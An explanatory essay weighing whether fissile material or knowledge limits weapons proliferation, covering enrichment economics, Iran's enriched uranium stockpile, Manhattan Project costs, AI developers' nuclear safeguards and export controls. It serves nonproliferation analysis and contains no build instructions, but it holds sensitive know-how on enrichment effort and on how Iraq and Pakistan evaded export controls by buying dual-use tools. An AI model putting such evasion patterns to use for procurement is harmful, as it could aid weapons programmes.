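# Knowledge or materials: what limits the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and what AI changes

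## The claim that materials, not knowledge, hold weapons back

Governments group nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together as weapons of mass destruction, and they have made many laws and spent heavily to keep them from spreading. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though the technology is eighty years old.

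A common explanation for why these weapons have not spread further is that their ingredients are hard to get. The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, but every weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and very few organisations can make it. This explanation matters more now that large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, will explain technical subjects to anyone who asks. If a lack of knowledge was never what limited the spread of weapons, making knowledge easier to get should do little harm.

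### Who makes the claim

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), written for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, calls access to nuclear material the "main bottleneck" for non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminal networks or individuals acting without a government. Lackner and Kara think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond such actors, but a crude, unreliable one might not be. The information needed to build a crude device may already be public, but fortified barriers and armed guards protect the uranium or plutonium. A month later, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, made the same judgement. It identifies the "principal bottleneck" as high-quality nuclear material "rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge".

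In its strongest form, the argument is that a group without fissile material cannot build a nuclear weapon, however well it understands the physics. If the group can already read enough to attempt a crude device, an AI model that explains the same information more clearly adds nothing, and the model cannot supply plutonium. On this view, people worried about nuclear terrorism should therefore focus on the places that hold the material. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on what AI models can do.

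The two documents count as roughly one piece of evidence. Both came from the same 2025 workshops, which the Forum funded and ran jointly with the Vienna centre, and the Forum calls its findings preliminary. Its members also have an obvious interest in a conclusion that moves attention from AI models to physical security. A bigger weakness is that the workshops did not cover weapon-building knowledge. So much of it is secret that the organisers chose to discuss the protection of facilities instead, and they invited experts to talk about theft and sabotage. Lackner and Kara go from saying there is "a possibility" that public information would be enough for a crude device to concluding that material is the main obstacle. That is a respectable expert judgement, but nobody at the workshops tested it.

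The claim has older and more independent support. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), written for the US Congress, called the difficulty of obtaining weapon material the "greatest single obstacle" for most countries that might want nuclear weapons.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, set out the opposing view that language models may soon replace some of the scarce experts a bomb programme needs. If so, a lack of knowledge would still limit some actors, and a model that supplied the missing knowledge would matter to them.

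Allison and Herzog, who also build a formal model of the race between hiding a programme and detecting it, accept that scarce fissile material has held proliferation back so far, but dispute whether it will continue to. AI developers mostly hedge. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI warns that models without safeguards could help people "swiftly overcome bottlenecks to weapons development". Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American warhead stockpile, on a classifier that separates worrying nuclear content from harmless content. This precaution makes sense only if some nuclear knowledge is worth guarding. OpenAI names both barriers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, describing the information and expertise for a working weapon as "significant, and classified" and fissile material and specialised equipment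 as hard to obtain.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that enough knowledge is already public. Part of the conflict arises because OpenAI is writing about a working nuclear weapon, while Lackner and Kara are writing about a crude device. The rest comes from treating "materials" and "knowledge" as single things.

### Five inputs and a test

A weapons programme needs at least five kinds of input, which are easier to picture in cheese-making. The *material* is the milk. The *equipment* is the vat and the press. *Explicit knowledge* is the recipe, or anything else that people can write down and pass on as text, drawings or code. *Tacit knowledge* is the cheesemaker's feel for when the curd is ready to cut, which people learn by practice and from other practitioners, and have trouble putting in writing. *Organisation* is the dairy as a business, with the money to pay its staff and the time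 to let the cheese age before selling it.

People tend to forget organizational ability when they argue about weapons. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists money and institutions able to run a large construction project as prerequisites alongside enriched uranium and physicists. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged, in the chapter on the bomb in *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), that a government's ability to manage a long, complex project and keep it secret may in many cases matter more than the technical hurdles.

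The argument about AI depends heavily on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." Dennis illustrates it with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator invented at Berkeley. The Berkeley group published many papers about it, yet other laboratories often failed to build one until they hired somebody who had worked on the original. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

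Tacit knowledge can also stop being tacit. When biologists first began using PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later standardised the procedure and built it into a machine, and today a newcomer needs only training on that machine. Allison and Herzog expect AI to wear down tacit barriers in nuclear work too. PCR shows that such barriers can fall, but that took a machine and years of standardisation by people who had every reason to share what they knew. A chatbot provides only text, and text was not enough for the cyclotron builders, who had plenty of it.

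A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits the result, so that more of the other inputs changes little. The definition comes with a test: add more of one input, hold the others fixed, and see whether the result changes. A dairy that has run out of milk makes no more cheese with a second recipe book. In the extreme case, where no input can stand in for any other, the relationship is

result = min(material, equipment, explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge, organisation)

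with each input measured by how much of the finished product it would allow. Only the smallest term counts. The claim about nuclear weapons amounts to saying that they follow this formula, or something near it, and that material is the smallest term.

Stated this way, the claim is weaker than it sounds. If a group obtained fissile material, the next-scarcest input would become the limit, and knowledge that had been useless to the group might become decisive. Two inputs can also be short at once. A group with neither material nor skilled people gains nothing from getting more of only one, so finding that extra information changes nothing does not prove that the group already knew enough. The formula also assumes that the inputs are separate, but knowledge may help somebody get or make the material. Lackner and Kara worry about this. The experts they consulted thought that AI's main uplift,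 meaning how much more a person can achieve with AI than with the tools available without it, would come in helping thieves or saboteurs choose a site and plan.

Historical cases rarely show clearly which input limits a weapons programme. The nearest case in Dennis is Pakistan, which according to press reports received blueprints for a bomb from China in 1982, together with enough highly enriched uranium (HEU, uranium containing 20 percent or more of the isotope U-235) for two. This sharply increased Pakistan's supply of both material and explicit knowledge, but Dennis concludes that it had "minimal effect" on the speed of the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn for themselves how to build the bomb. If he is right, Pakistan's bottleneck at that point was tacit knowledge, rather than material or blueprints.

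This case supports only limited conclusions. Dennis himself questions how reliable the press reports are, and nobody can know how long Pakistan would have taken in the 1980s without the Chinese gift. He also measures how quickly Pakistan got its bomb, and his general view is that missing tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more likely to fail early, but does not stop it. So the test can give different answers for the same input, depending on whether one asks if a country will succeed or how soon.

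### What "materials" means

"Materials" can mean at least three things in this debate. The first is raw material, such as natural uranium. If this is what the word means, the claim is false, because the Office of Technology Assessment described uranium ore and oxide as "widely available". No one can make a nuclear explosive from uranium as it comes out of the ground, because only about 0.7 percent of it is U-235. The IAEA has traditionally not counted ore or ore concentrate as nuclear material for safeguards purposes until a plant converts it into a form fit for enrichment or fuel.

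"Materials" can also mean weapon-usable material, which is HEU or separated plutonium. Lackner and Kara and the Forum mean this kind of material, and their claim is strongest for it. The material is scarce because it is hard to make and its owners guard it.

"Materials" can also mean the equipment that turns raw material into weapon-usable material: enrichment plants for uranium, and for plutonium, reactors and the reprocessing plants that separate it from used fuel. For a government with ore and a budget, weapon-usable material is scarce mostly because this equipment is. But designing, building and running the equipment takes knowledge, and the congressional analysts noted that specific designs for producing bomb-grade material can be difficult to develop. A shortage of highly enriched uranium may therefore result from a shortage of engineers.

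Scarcity due to geology is easily confused with scarcity due to difficult engineering. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes plutonium and enriched uranium as "specialized minerals" and nuclear technology as dependent on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". But enriched uranium is made in factories, and the plutonium in weapons is made in reactors. The commentary's larger point, that AI has no input as easy to withhold as fissile material, still holds. The mistake matters for forecasts, though, because scarcity due to engineering can shrink as skills and tools spread, while scarcity due to geology would last however much people learned.

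### Who is building, and what

A small group cannot realistically make its own fissile material. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, even the straightforward routes require a modest technological infrastructure and hundreds of millions of dollars. The group would have to steal or buy the material, so instructions for running an enrichment plant would not help it. The claim that materials, not knowledge, hold weapons back fits this case best, though it still assumes the group has people who can do the remaining work.

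A state can produce its own material because it has land, universities, a budget and time. South Africa mined its own uranium, but as Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* recounts, it did not know how to build or run a nuclear programme and at first had to send its scientists to European and American laboratories to learn. Iraq spent many billions of dollars on its programme before 1991, ten to twenty times what the congressional analysts thought a minimal open effort would cost. States also usually want more than a crude device. A warhead that can fly on a missile and survive years in storage takes extra development. The same analysts thought experienced foreign designers could speed up a programme considerably, mainly by steering it away from designs that would not work. Knowledge therefore saves a state time even where material is the largest obstacle. An article in TIME complains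 that AI companies' safety work is preoccupied with the lone terrorist making a virus and under-examines states and organised groups.

The answer depends at least as much on the kind of weapon. A nuclear weapon produces no nuclear explosion unless its builder has a minimum amount of material and meets exacting conditions, so a shortfall in one input can make it fail completely. The harm from chemical and biological weapons grows roughly with the amount released, and a half-successful effort can still kill people. Their starting materials are far more ordinary. In 1993 the congressional analysts found that many of the basic chemicals had commercial uses, that potential biological agents were available from nature or from suppliers, and that industry employed many people with relevant training. They estimated that a large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million and a substantial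 chemical one tens of millions, compared with about $200 million for the cheapest open route to one nuclear bomb a year.

Those estimates are old, and they describe what a government could do with trained staff. A novice working alone could still fail at a process that the analysts considered easy for a state laboratory. But the direction of the comparison is hard to dispute. Where materials are easier to get, skill and organisation are more likely to be the bottlenecks, and help from an AI model could make more difference. The Frontier Model Forum similarly observes that dangerous knowledge is easier to single out in biology and chemistry than in the nuclear field.

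OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ranks the risks similarly. The company tracks biological and chemical capabilities closely and requires safeguards once a model passes a set threshold, while nuclear and radiological capabilities sit in a second tier for further research. This is partly because a first-tier risk must be measurable as well as dangerous, and OpenAI says that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2024) had already noticed that much of the early testing concentrated on chemistry and biology, and proposed judging models by the separate ways they might help each kind of weapons programme. According to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, AI systems can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot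 experiments, but even for chemical and biological weapons, the practical difficulty of production leaves substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real-world risk.

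## Producing and guarding fissile material

Only governments have ever made HEU or separated plutonium in the quantities a weapon needs. Both begin as natural uranium. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) lists the steps of the nuclear industry as mining and milling, conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, electricity generation, storage of spent fuel and reprocessing. A country that wants only electricity may have good reasons to do any of them. The paper identifies enrichment and reprocessing as the most sensitive steps because they can yield weapon-usable material.

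### From ore to weapon-usable material

Uranium mining is an ordinary industry. Kazakhstan, Canada, Namibia and Australia produce most of the world's supply, and mills turn the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. Anyone with satellite pictures can find a mine, but can't tell from them whether it feeds power stations or a weapons programme. A chemical plant then purifies the concentrate and converts it into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when mildly heated. The chemicals involved are corrosive, but many countries' chemical industries could manage the work. Full safeguards begin at roughly this stage.

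Enrichment is much harder. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is the isotope U-238, which is chemically almost identical to U-235, so a plant has to separate the atoms by mass, which differs by about 1 percent. Gas centrifuges do this by spinning the hexafluoride very fast. A single centrifuge achieves little, so engineers link many into cascades, in which each stage enriches the gas slightly more. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 cascades when Israel attacked in June 2025. The expense comes from making thousands of precise machines and keeping them running, and exporting governments restrict sales of many of the parts.

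Enrichment has become cheaper and easier to hide as the technology has improved. The United States' main enrichment plant in the Second World War was one of the largest buildings in the world. Centrifuge plants need far less space and electricity, and Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow.

Plutonium is made in reactors, where some of the U-238 in uranium fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. It stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. A reactor is expensive and gives off heat that satellites can detect. The used fuel would kill an unprotected worker, so a reprocessing plant has to chop, dissolve and separate it by remote control behind thick shielding. Scientists published the basic chemistry in the 1950s, but the shielded plant is expensive and releases gases that monitors can detect outside. Inspectors watch this route by counting fuel as it enters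 and leaves the reactor.

The last stage, turning the material into a weapon, is the hardest to detect. Allison and Herzog note that a state can do this work in small laboratories or scattered facilities, while enrichment and reprocessing usually produce emissions or need large sites. Governments have long concentrated their monitoring on the production of fissile material, both because scarce material constrains weapons programs and because production is where inspectors have the best chance of noticing one. The second reason would hold even if knowledge were as scarce as material.

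Detection was never very reliable. Allison and Herzog recall that safeguards largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme, which came to light only in 1991. Iraq had used undeclared sites and foreign suppliers. At about the same time, the case of North Korea showed how hard it was to check that a government had declared everything it had.

### What the Manhattan Project paid for

People who think material is the bottleneck often cite the cost of the first atomic bombs. The usual figures come from *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study of American nuclear spending edited by Stephen Schwartz. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists them by site through 1945.

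| Site or purpose | Cost (millions of dollars at the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design and assembly | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the fissile material, took 84 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, while Los Alamos took 4 percent. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, argues that the bomb was therefore more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, telling Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein attributes Germany's failure to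 build a bomb less to its physicists' errors than to the fact that it never came close to turning laboratory science into an industry.

This is good evidence that weapon-usable material was the most expensive part of the project. It is weaker evidence that material was the bottleneck, because a cheap part of a project can hold up an expensive one. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that its intended plutonium bomb would not work, and it had to reorganise around a more difficult design. If it had not found a design that worked, Hanford's $390 million would have produced plutonium that nobody could use in a bomb. The 4 percent share shows that physicists and workshops cost less than factories, not how much the project needed them.

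The United States also spent much of the factory money because it didn't know which methods would work. It built three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, each using a different method, and a plutonium complex at Hanford. Wellerstein explains that it built the heavy water plants only in case graphite proved unsuitable for Hanford's reactors. A later government could save much of this money by reading which methods had succeeded. The Office of Technology Assessment's $200 million route to one bomb a year would have cost about a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Knowledge surely accounts for some of that saving, but the two programmes also differ enormously in scale and urgency.

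Wellerstein found that nearly three-quarters of the money went on plant, which he takes to mean construction and other one-off costs, and the rest on operations. The United States was paying for plants that could keep producing material long after the first few bombs. It eventually produced 745.3 tonnes of HEU and 103.5 tonnes of plutonium for its weapons, according to NTI, a nonproliferation organisation. Dividing the cost of the wartime plants by the few bombs of 1945 therefore makes material look more expensive than it would be for a programme of ordinary length.

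Building the plants also took knowledge. The US government's official account of the bomb, published in 1945, could describe the physics fairly freely because physicists elsewhere already knew most of it. Wellerstein says it left out the hard parts: the chemistry, the metallurgy, the engineering know-how and the construction of the plants. An accountant would count all of this as spending on material. The fact that most of the cost went to material therefore supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw, that knowing the physics of a bomb gets a government only a small part of the way. It doesn't show how much of the rest depended on physical facilities and how much on skill.

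### Can anyone control the ore?

In the same accounts, "special operating materials", which Wellerstein describes as mostly uranium with some graphite, fluorine and other supplies, came to about 5 percent of the total. This counts against the idea that raw uranium is the obstacle, but a cheap input can still be a bottleneck if somebody manages to cut off the supply. Governments have tried this with uranium, and the results in India and Israel were very different.

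India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the main exporting countries gradually stopped selling it uranium. India's own ore is poor, and its mines did not keep pace with its new power reactors. By 2008 those reactors were running at about half their capacity for lack of fuel. That September the exporting countries exempted India from their rules, imports started, and the reactors' output recovered.

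The ore controls deprived India of a lot of electricity but did not prevent it from building nuclear weapons. India was able to test several in 1998, during the embargo, because its government could decide which reactors received the uranium it had. For the same reason, critics of the 2008 exemption warned that imported fuel for power stations would free Indian uranium for bombs.

In 1968 Israel obtained about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate for a single reactor at Dimona. It arranged for a West German company to buy the uranium for delivery to Italy, then took the cargo at sea after the freighter left Antwerp. The paperwork was in order when the uranium was sold, but nobody checked in time whether it had reached Italy. Euratom, the European agency responsible for keeping track of nuclear material, found out months later that it was missing, and the public did not hear about it until 1977.

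The two cases differ mostly in quantity. A large power reactor uses about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so a country with a fleet of them needs regular, visible imports. The IAEA treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as enough to matter for one weapon. Israel's single cargo would have fuelled one large power reactor for about a year, but it could supply a small military reactor for much longer. World mines produce tens of thousands of tonnes a year, and a weapons programme can run on an amount that would hardly stand out in the market. It can also mine its own uranium, as South Africa did.

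Ore controls can therefore slow and complicate a programme, especially if the country also wants nuclear electricity, but they are a poor way to stop it. IAEA inspectors seem to agree. In 2025 the agency reported that it had lost track of Iran's uranium concentrate and would never be able to reconstruct the record, but it was much more worried about the enriched uranium.

### Safeguards and the world's stocks

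Under a safeguards agreement, a government declares its nuclear material and gives inspectors the designs of its plants. The inspectors compare the government's accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample. Between visits, they use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material since they last measured it. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it breaks, the inspectors have to measure everything again, and they may be unable to reconstruct some of what happened in the gap.

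Safeguards are meant to warn other governments early enough to respond if nuclear material goes missing. The country that holds the material is responsible for guards, fences and vaults, and the IAEA has no force that could stop a government from taking its own plutonium out of storage. To decide how much missing material warrants an alarm, the IAEA uses the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or HEU containing 25 kilograms of U-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacture. They are a rule for planning inspections, and critics have argued for decades that a skilled weapons designer could make a bomb with less.

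By that measure, the world has a great deal of weapon-usable material, though it is scarce for people who do not already own some. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, estimates that at the start of 2025 there were about 1,240 tonnes of HEU that had not been through a reactor and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. The plutonium alone amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities.

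Most fissile material lies outside the inspection system. IPFM estimates that about 1,100 tonnes of the HEU are in weapons or available for them. International inspectors cover the roughly 4 tonnes in countries without nuclear weapons and 3.8 tonnes of French civilian material, which together make up well under 1 percent of the total. About 430 of the 570 tonnes of plutonium are not directly available for weapons, and much of that is left over from civilian reprocessing in Britain, France, Russia and Japan. Even so, only about 165 tonnes of plutonium are under international safeguards or monitoring. That figure includes 15 tonnes in Russia that American inspectors have a right to check under a 1997 agreement, though IPFM thinks it unlikely that they currently do.

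Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, more than 5,500 significant quantities, and has no nuclear weapons. The plutonium is under safeguards and some of it is stored in Europe, so Japan could not get hold of all of it immediately. Still, Japan has no bomb because it has chosen not to build one, not because it lacks fissile material. The bottleneck formula does not account for that choice.

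After the Cold War the United States and Russia pledged to take weapon material permanently out of use, but the stocks are no longer shrinking as promised. IPFM reports that the United States ended its programme for diluting and disposing of surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry, and that Russia formally left their joint disposal agreement that October. India and Pakistan are still producing material for weapons, and Israel probably is too, which adds to the amount that must be guarded.

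### Iran's enriched uranium

Iran is the best current test of the claim about material because it has already done most of the difficult enrichment. An example with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium shows why. About 7 are U-235 and 993 are U-238, and a perfect plant would keep all 7 and remove only U-238. To reach the 5 percent U-235 typical of power-reactor fuel, it would have to remove about 860 of the U-238 atoms, leaving only 133.

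Real plants lose some U-235, and the effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed. Engineers measure this effort in units of "separative work". The usual published estimates give the following shares of the work needed to reach 90 percent U-235, normally called weapons-grade. The shares vary a little with how much U-235 a plant is assumed to leave in its waste.

| Enrichment | U-238 atoms remaining for every 7 of U-235 | Share of the work already done |
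|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 993 | none |
| 5% | 133 | two-thirds to three-quarters |
| 20% | 28 | about 90% |
| 60% | about 5 | 97 to 99% |
| 90% | about 1 | all of it |

A government making ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and one with a large stock at 60 percent has very little left to do. This is why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped both the level of enrichment and the size of the stock. The United States announced its withdrawal in May 2018. Iran began to breach the limits a year later, dropped its commitments in February 2021 and had the IAEA's additional cameras and monitoring equipment removed in June 2022. Iran already had the ore, centrifuges and engineers while the agreement was working, so its enriched uranium was scarce largely because it had agreed to the limits.

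The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing. Of this, 440.9 kilograms were enriched up to 60 percent, 184.1 kilograms up to 20 percent and 6,024.4 kilograms up to 5 percent. The 60 percent stock had grown by 32.3 kilograms since the previous quarterly report, while the 20 percent stock had fallen by 90.4 kilograms, presumably because Iran was enriching it further to make the 60 percent material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) also reports that inspectors had directly verified all but 8 kilograms of the 60 percent material, which makes the figure for that stock before the bombing unusually reliable.

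At 60 percent enrichment, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contain up to about 265 kilograms of U-235, or a little over ten significant quantities, which is the source of the familiar claim that Iran has enough for ten bombs. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, includes the necessary condition that Iran would first have to enrich the uranium further. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Associated Press that having the stock does not mean Iran has a weapon (Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). Iran says its programme is peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

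Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants, but in early 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the enriched uranium was intact. The agency also confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic around the entrance, and Grossi said in March that he thought a significant amount of the most enriched uranium was there. That judgment rests on satellite pictures and on where the material was before the bombing, because no inspector has been inside since.

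Since then the IAEA has learned very little. Iran and the agency agreed on an inspection procedure in September 2025, but Iran cancelled it in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA told its member states that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stock. In November it was still asking for access and called the lack of it "a matter of serious proliferation concern", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have been able to visit the Bushehr power station, most recently on 12 to 15 September, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). But Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and is not the main concern. Iran's uranium is still legally under safeguards, but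 that status does not guarantee that the IAEA can account for it.

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any uranium. It also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because it lost access in 2021 to the workshops that make them. Starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent, Iran would need only a small fraction of the enrichment capacity it once had. An unknown workshop and some spare centrifuges are therefore a more immediate concern than they would be if Iran had to start from natural uranium.

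Material is still an obstacle. Iran may have trouble reaching uranium in damaged tunnels without being seen, and any visible attempt could bring another attack. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reported that Grossi said in October there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities. But these problems of access and secrecy would take less time to solve than building an enrichment industry did, and a country that solved them would not have to start from scratch.

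Iran would still have to turn the uranium gas into metal and the metal into a weapon. The bombing damaged its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, including the area for producing metal. Israel also killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, by its own account, which makes sense only if it thought their skills were hard to replace. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Israel was right, because nobody has published a reliable account of how much of the pre-2003 work survives or who remembers how to do it. Pakistan is the closest precedent, and if Dennis is right, the HEU and blueprints it got from China barely sped up its weapons program.

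## Nuclear export controls and how states got around them

Enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing plants contain thousands of specialised parts, and few countries can make all of them. Supplier countries therefore use export controls, which require a government licence before listed materials, equipment or technology leave the country. Iraq, Pakistan, Libya and North Korea all got past these controls to some extent, with very different results. Their purchases give a rough idea of how much extra equipment helps a weapons programme.

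### From application to delivery

When a British company gets an order for industrial equipment from a trading firm abroad, it first has to check whether the goods are on either of two nuclear control lists.

The *trigger list* covers nuclear material and anything "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing it, such as an enrichment plant or its parts. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not supply these items to a country without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so fifteen supplier countries met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a list. Exporting anything on it triggers safeguards, hence the name. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, now has 39 members and still revises the list, most recently in November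 2025, according to the official texts in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

The *dual-use list* covers goods with ordinary civilian uses that can also serve a weapons programme, such as certain machine tools. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of 48 governments, maintains this list and its own trigger list. The NSG grew out of meetings that seven governments began in London in 1975, after India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. No government could examine every sale of pumps and steel, so the NSG lists only dual-use goods that it considers "significant" and "controllable", and describes them narrowly.

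Neither body has legal power over its members. Each government writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The United States wrote one set of NSG changes into its law in August 2023, according to Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates CCL Changes Based on Nuclear Supplier Group Commitments*.

A company exporting listed goods applies for a licence. For trigger-list goods, according to the UK government's *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology*, British officials ask for details of earlier applications involving the same items, user and purpose, and of any larger project the sale belongs to. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) also require the buyer's government to promise formally that the goods will not contribute to a nuclear explosive. For dual-use goods, the buyer normally signs an end-use statement saying what the goods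 are for and where they will go. Identifying the end user can be difficult. WorldECR's *‘Legitimate differences’ fuel nuclear end-use confusion* (2020) describes governments reaching different answers when, for example, nuclear fuel goes first to a company that will process it for somebody else.

Officials then compare the application with what they know about the buyer. To keep buyers from taking a refused request to another country, NSG members tell one another when they refuse a dual-use sale. They have also agreed to consult the government that refused it before approving the same sale.

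Goods on neither list may still need a licence under a *catch-all clause*. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) apply this clause to goods that "are or may be intended" for a nuclear explosive. A government can use it to stop the sale of almost anything, but only if the company or an official has a reason to suspect the buyer.

Customs officers make the last check before delivery. They can hold a shipment if it does not match its paperwork or if another government has warned them about it, but they open only a small share of the containers that pass through a port. After delivery, safeguards inspectors check on trigger-list goods. For most dual-use goods, the exporting government has little to rely on except the buyer's signed assurance about how the goods will be used.

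Refusals are rare, as the NSG intends, and nearly all have concerned countries with nuclear activities outside safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also promises its members the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and many developing countries think the suppliers' rules break this promise. China, itself an NSG member, has put their complaint to the UN General Assembly in three resolutions since 2021, each with more support than the last (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann 2025, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*). Suppliers could catch more by making the lists much longer, but they would lose some of the cooperation the controls depend on.

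The lists also cover knowledge, including drawings, instructions and software for the listed equipment, but the NSG exempts public-domain information and basic scientific research. A company therefore needs a licence to email drawings of its enrichment plant to a foreign customer, but not to send a textbook. Export controls can limit the spread of a company's private know-how, but not of knowledge that is already public.

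### Iraq bought the tools instead of the parts

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. After Israel bombed its French-built reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. It worked mainly on centrifuges and on an electromagnetic method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then given up. Much of the information about that method was public.

Most of what Iraq bought from European and other companies was ordinary industrial equipment, such as machine tools, electrical supplies and special metals. It also paid several German engineers for centrifuge drawings and advice. Iraqi workshops then used the equipment to make parts that would have needed safeguards if Iraq had tried to import them whole. The NSG's official history describes this method but attributes it to "one state party" without naming Iraq.

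SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* classes the known diversions of peaceful imports to weapons programmes as export control failures, but in Iraq's case many licensing officials had no rule that covered the goods. The controls did catch some purchases. In March 1990 British customs officers, working with American agents, made arrests at Heathrow airport over electrical parts suitable for nuclear weapons. But nobody outside Iraq put the separate purchases together and recognised the size of the programme.

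Iraq's programme was discovered because the country lost the 1991 Gulf War. The ceasefire terms gave IAEA inspectors access to any site they chose, and a defector told Western governments about the electromagnetic equipment. In June inspectors photographed trucks driving some of it away while Iraqi guards fired into the air. They later found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, although it was close to success with some of the equipment. Iraq had bought what it wanted but still needed most of a decade of engineering.

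The discovery changed the rules quickly. The NSG had not met since 1978. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British government archives to show that the main reason was a dispute with France. The United States, Britain and Canada wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, and France would not agree. The members chose to stop meeting, which left nobody to deal with the group's other problems. By the time they met again in 1991, France had changed its position.

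In 1992 the supplier states made safeguards on all of a country's nuclear activities a condition of supply and agreed on the first dual-use list. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* says the list covered some 65 items and took effect in January 1993. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to places a government has not declared. Allison and Herzog note that it applies only in countries that accept it.

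### Khan goes from buying to selling

Stewart found that by 1976 Britain knew Pakistan was buying uncontrolled equipment for its nuclear programme, so suppliers could have learned about dual-use goods fifteen years earlier than they did. Because the NSG was not meeting regularly, Britain took several years to get other suppliers to restrict even particular items.

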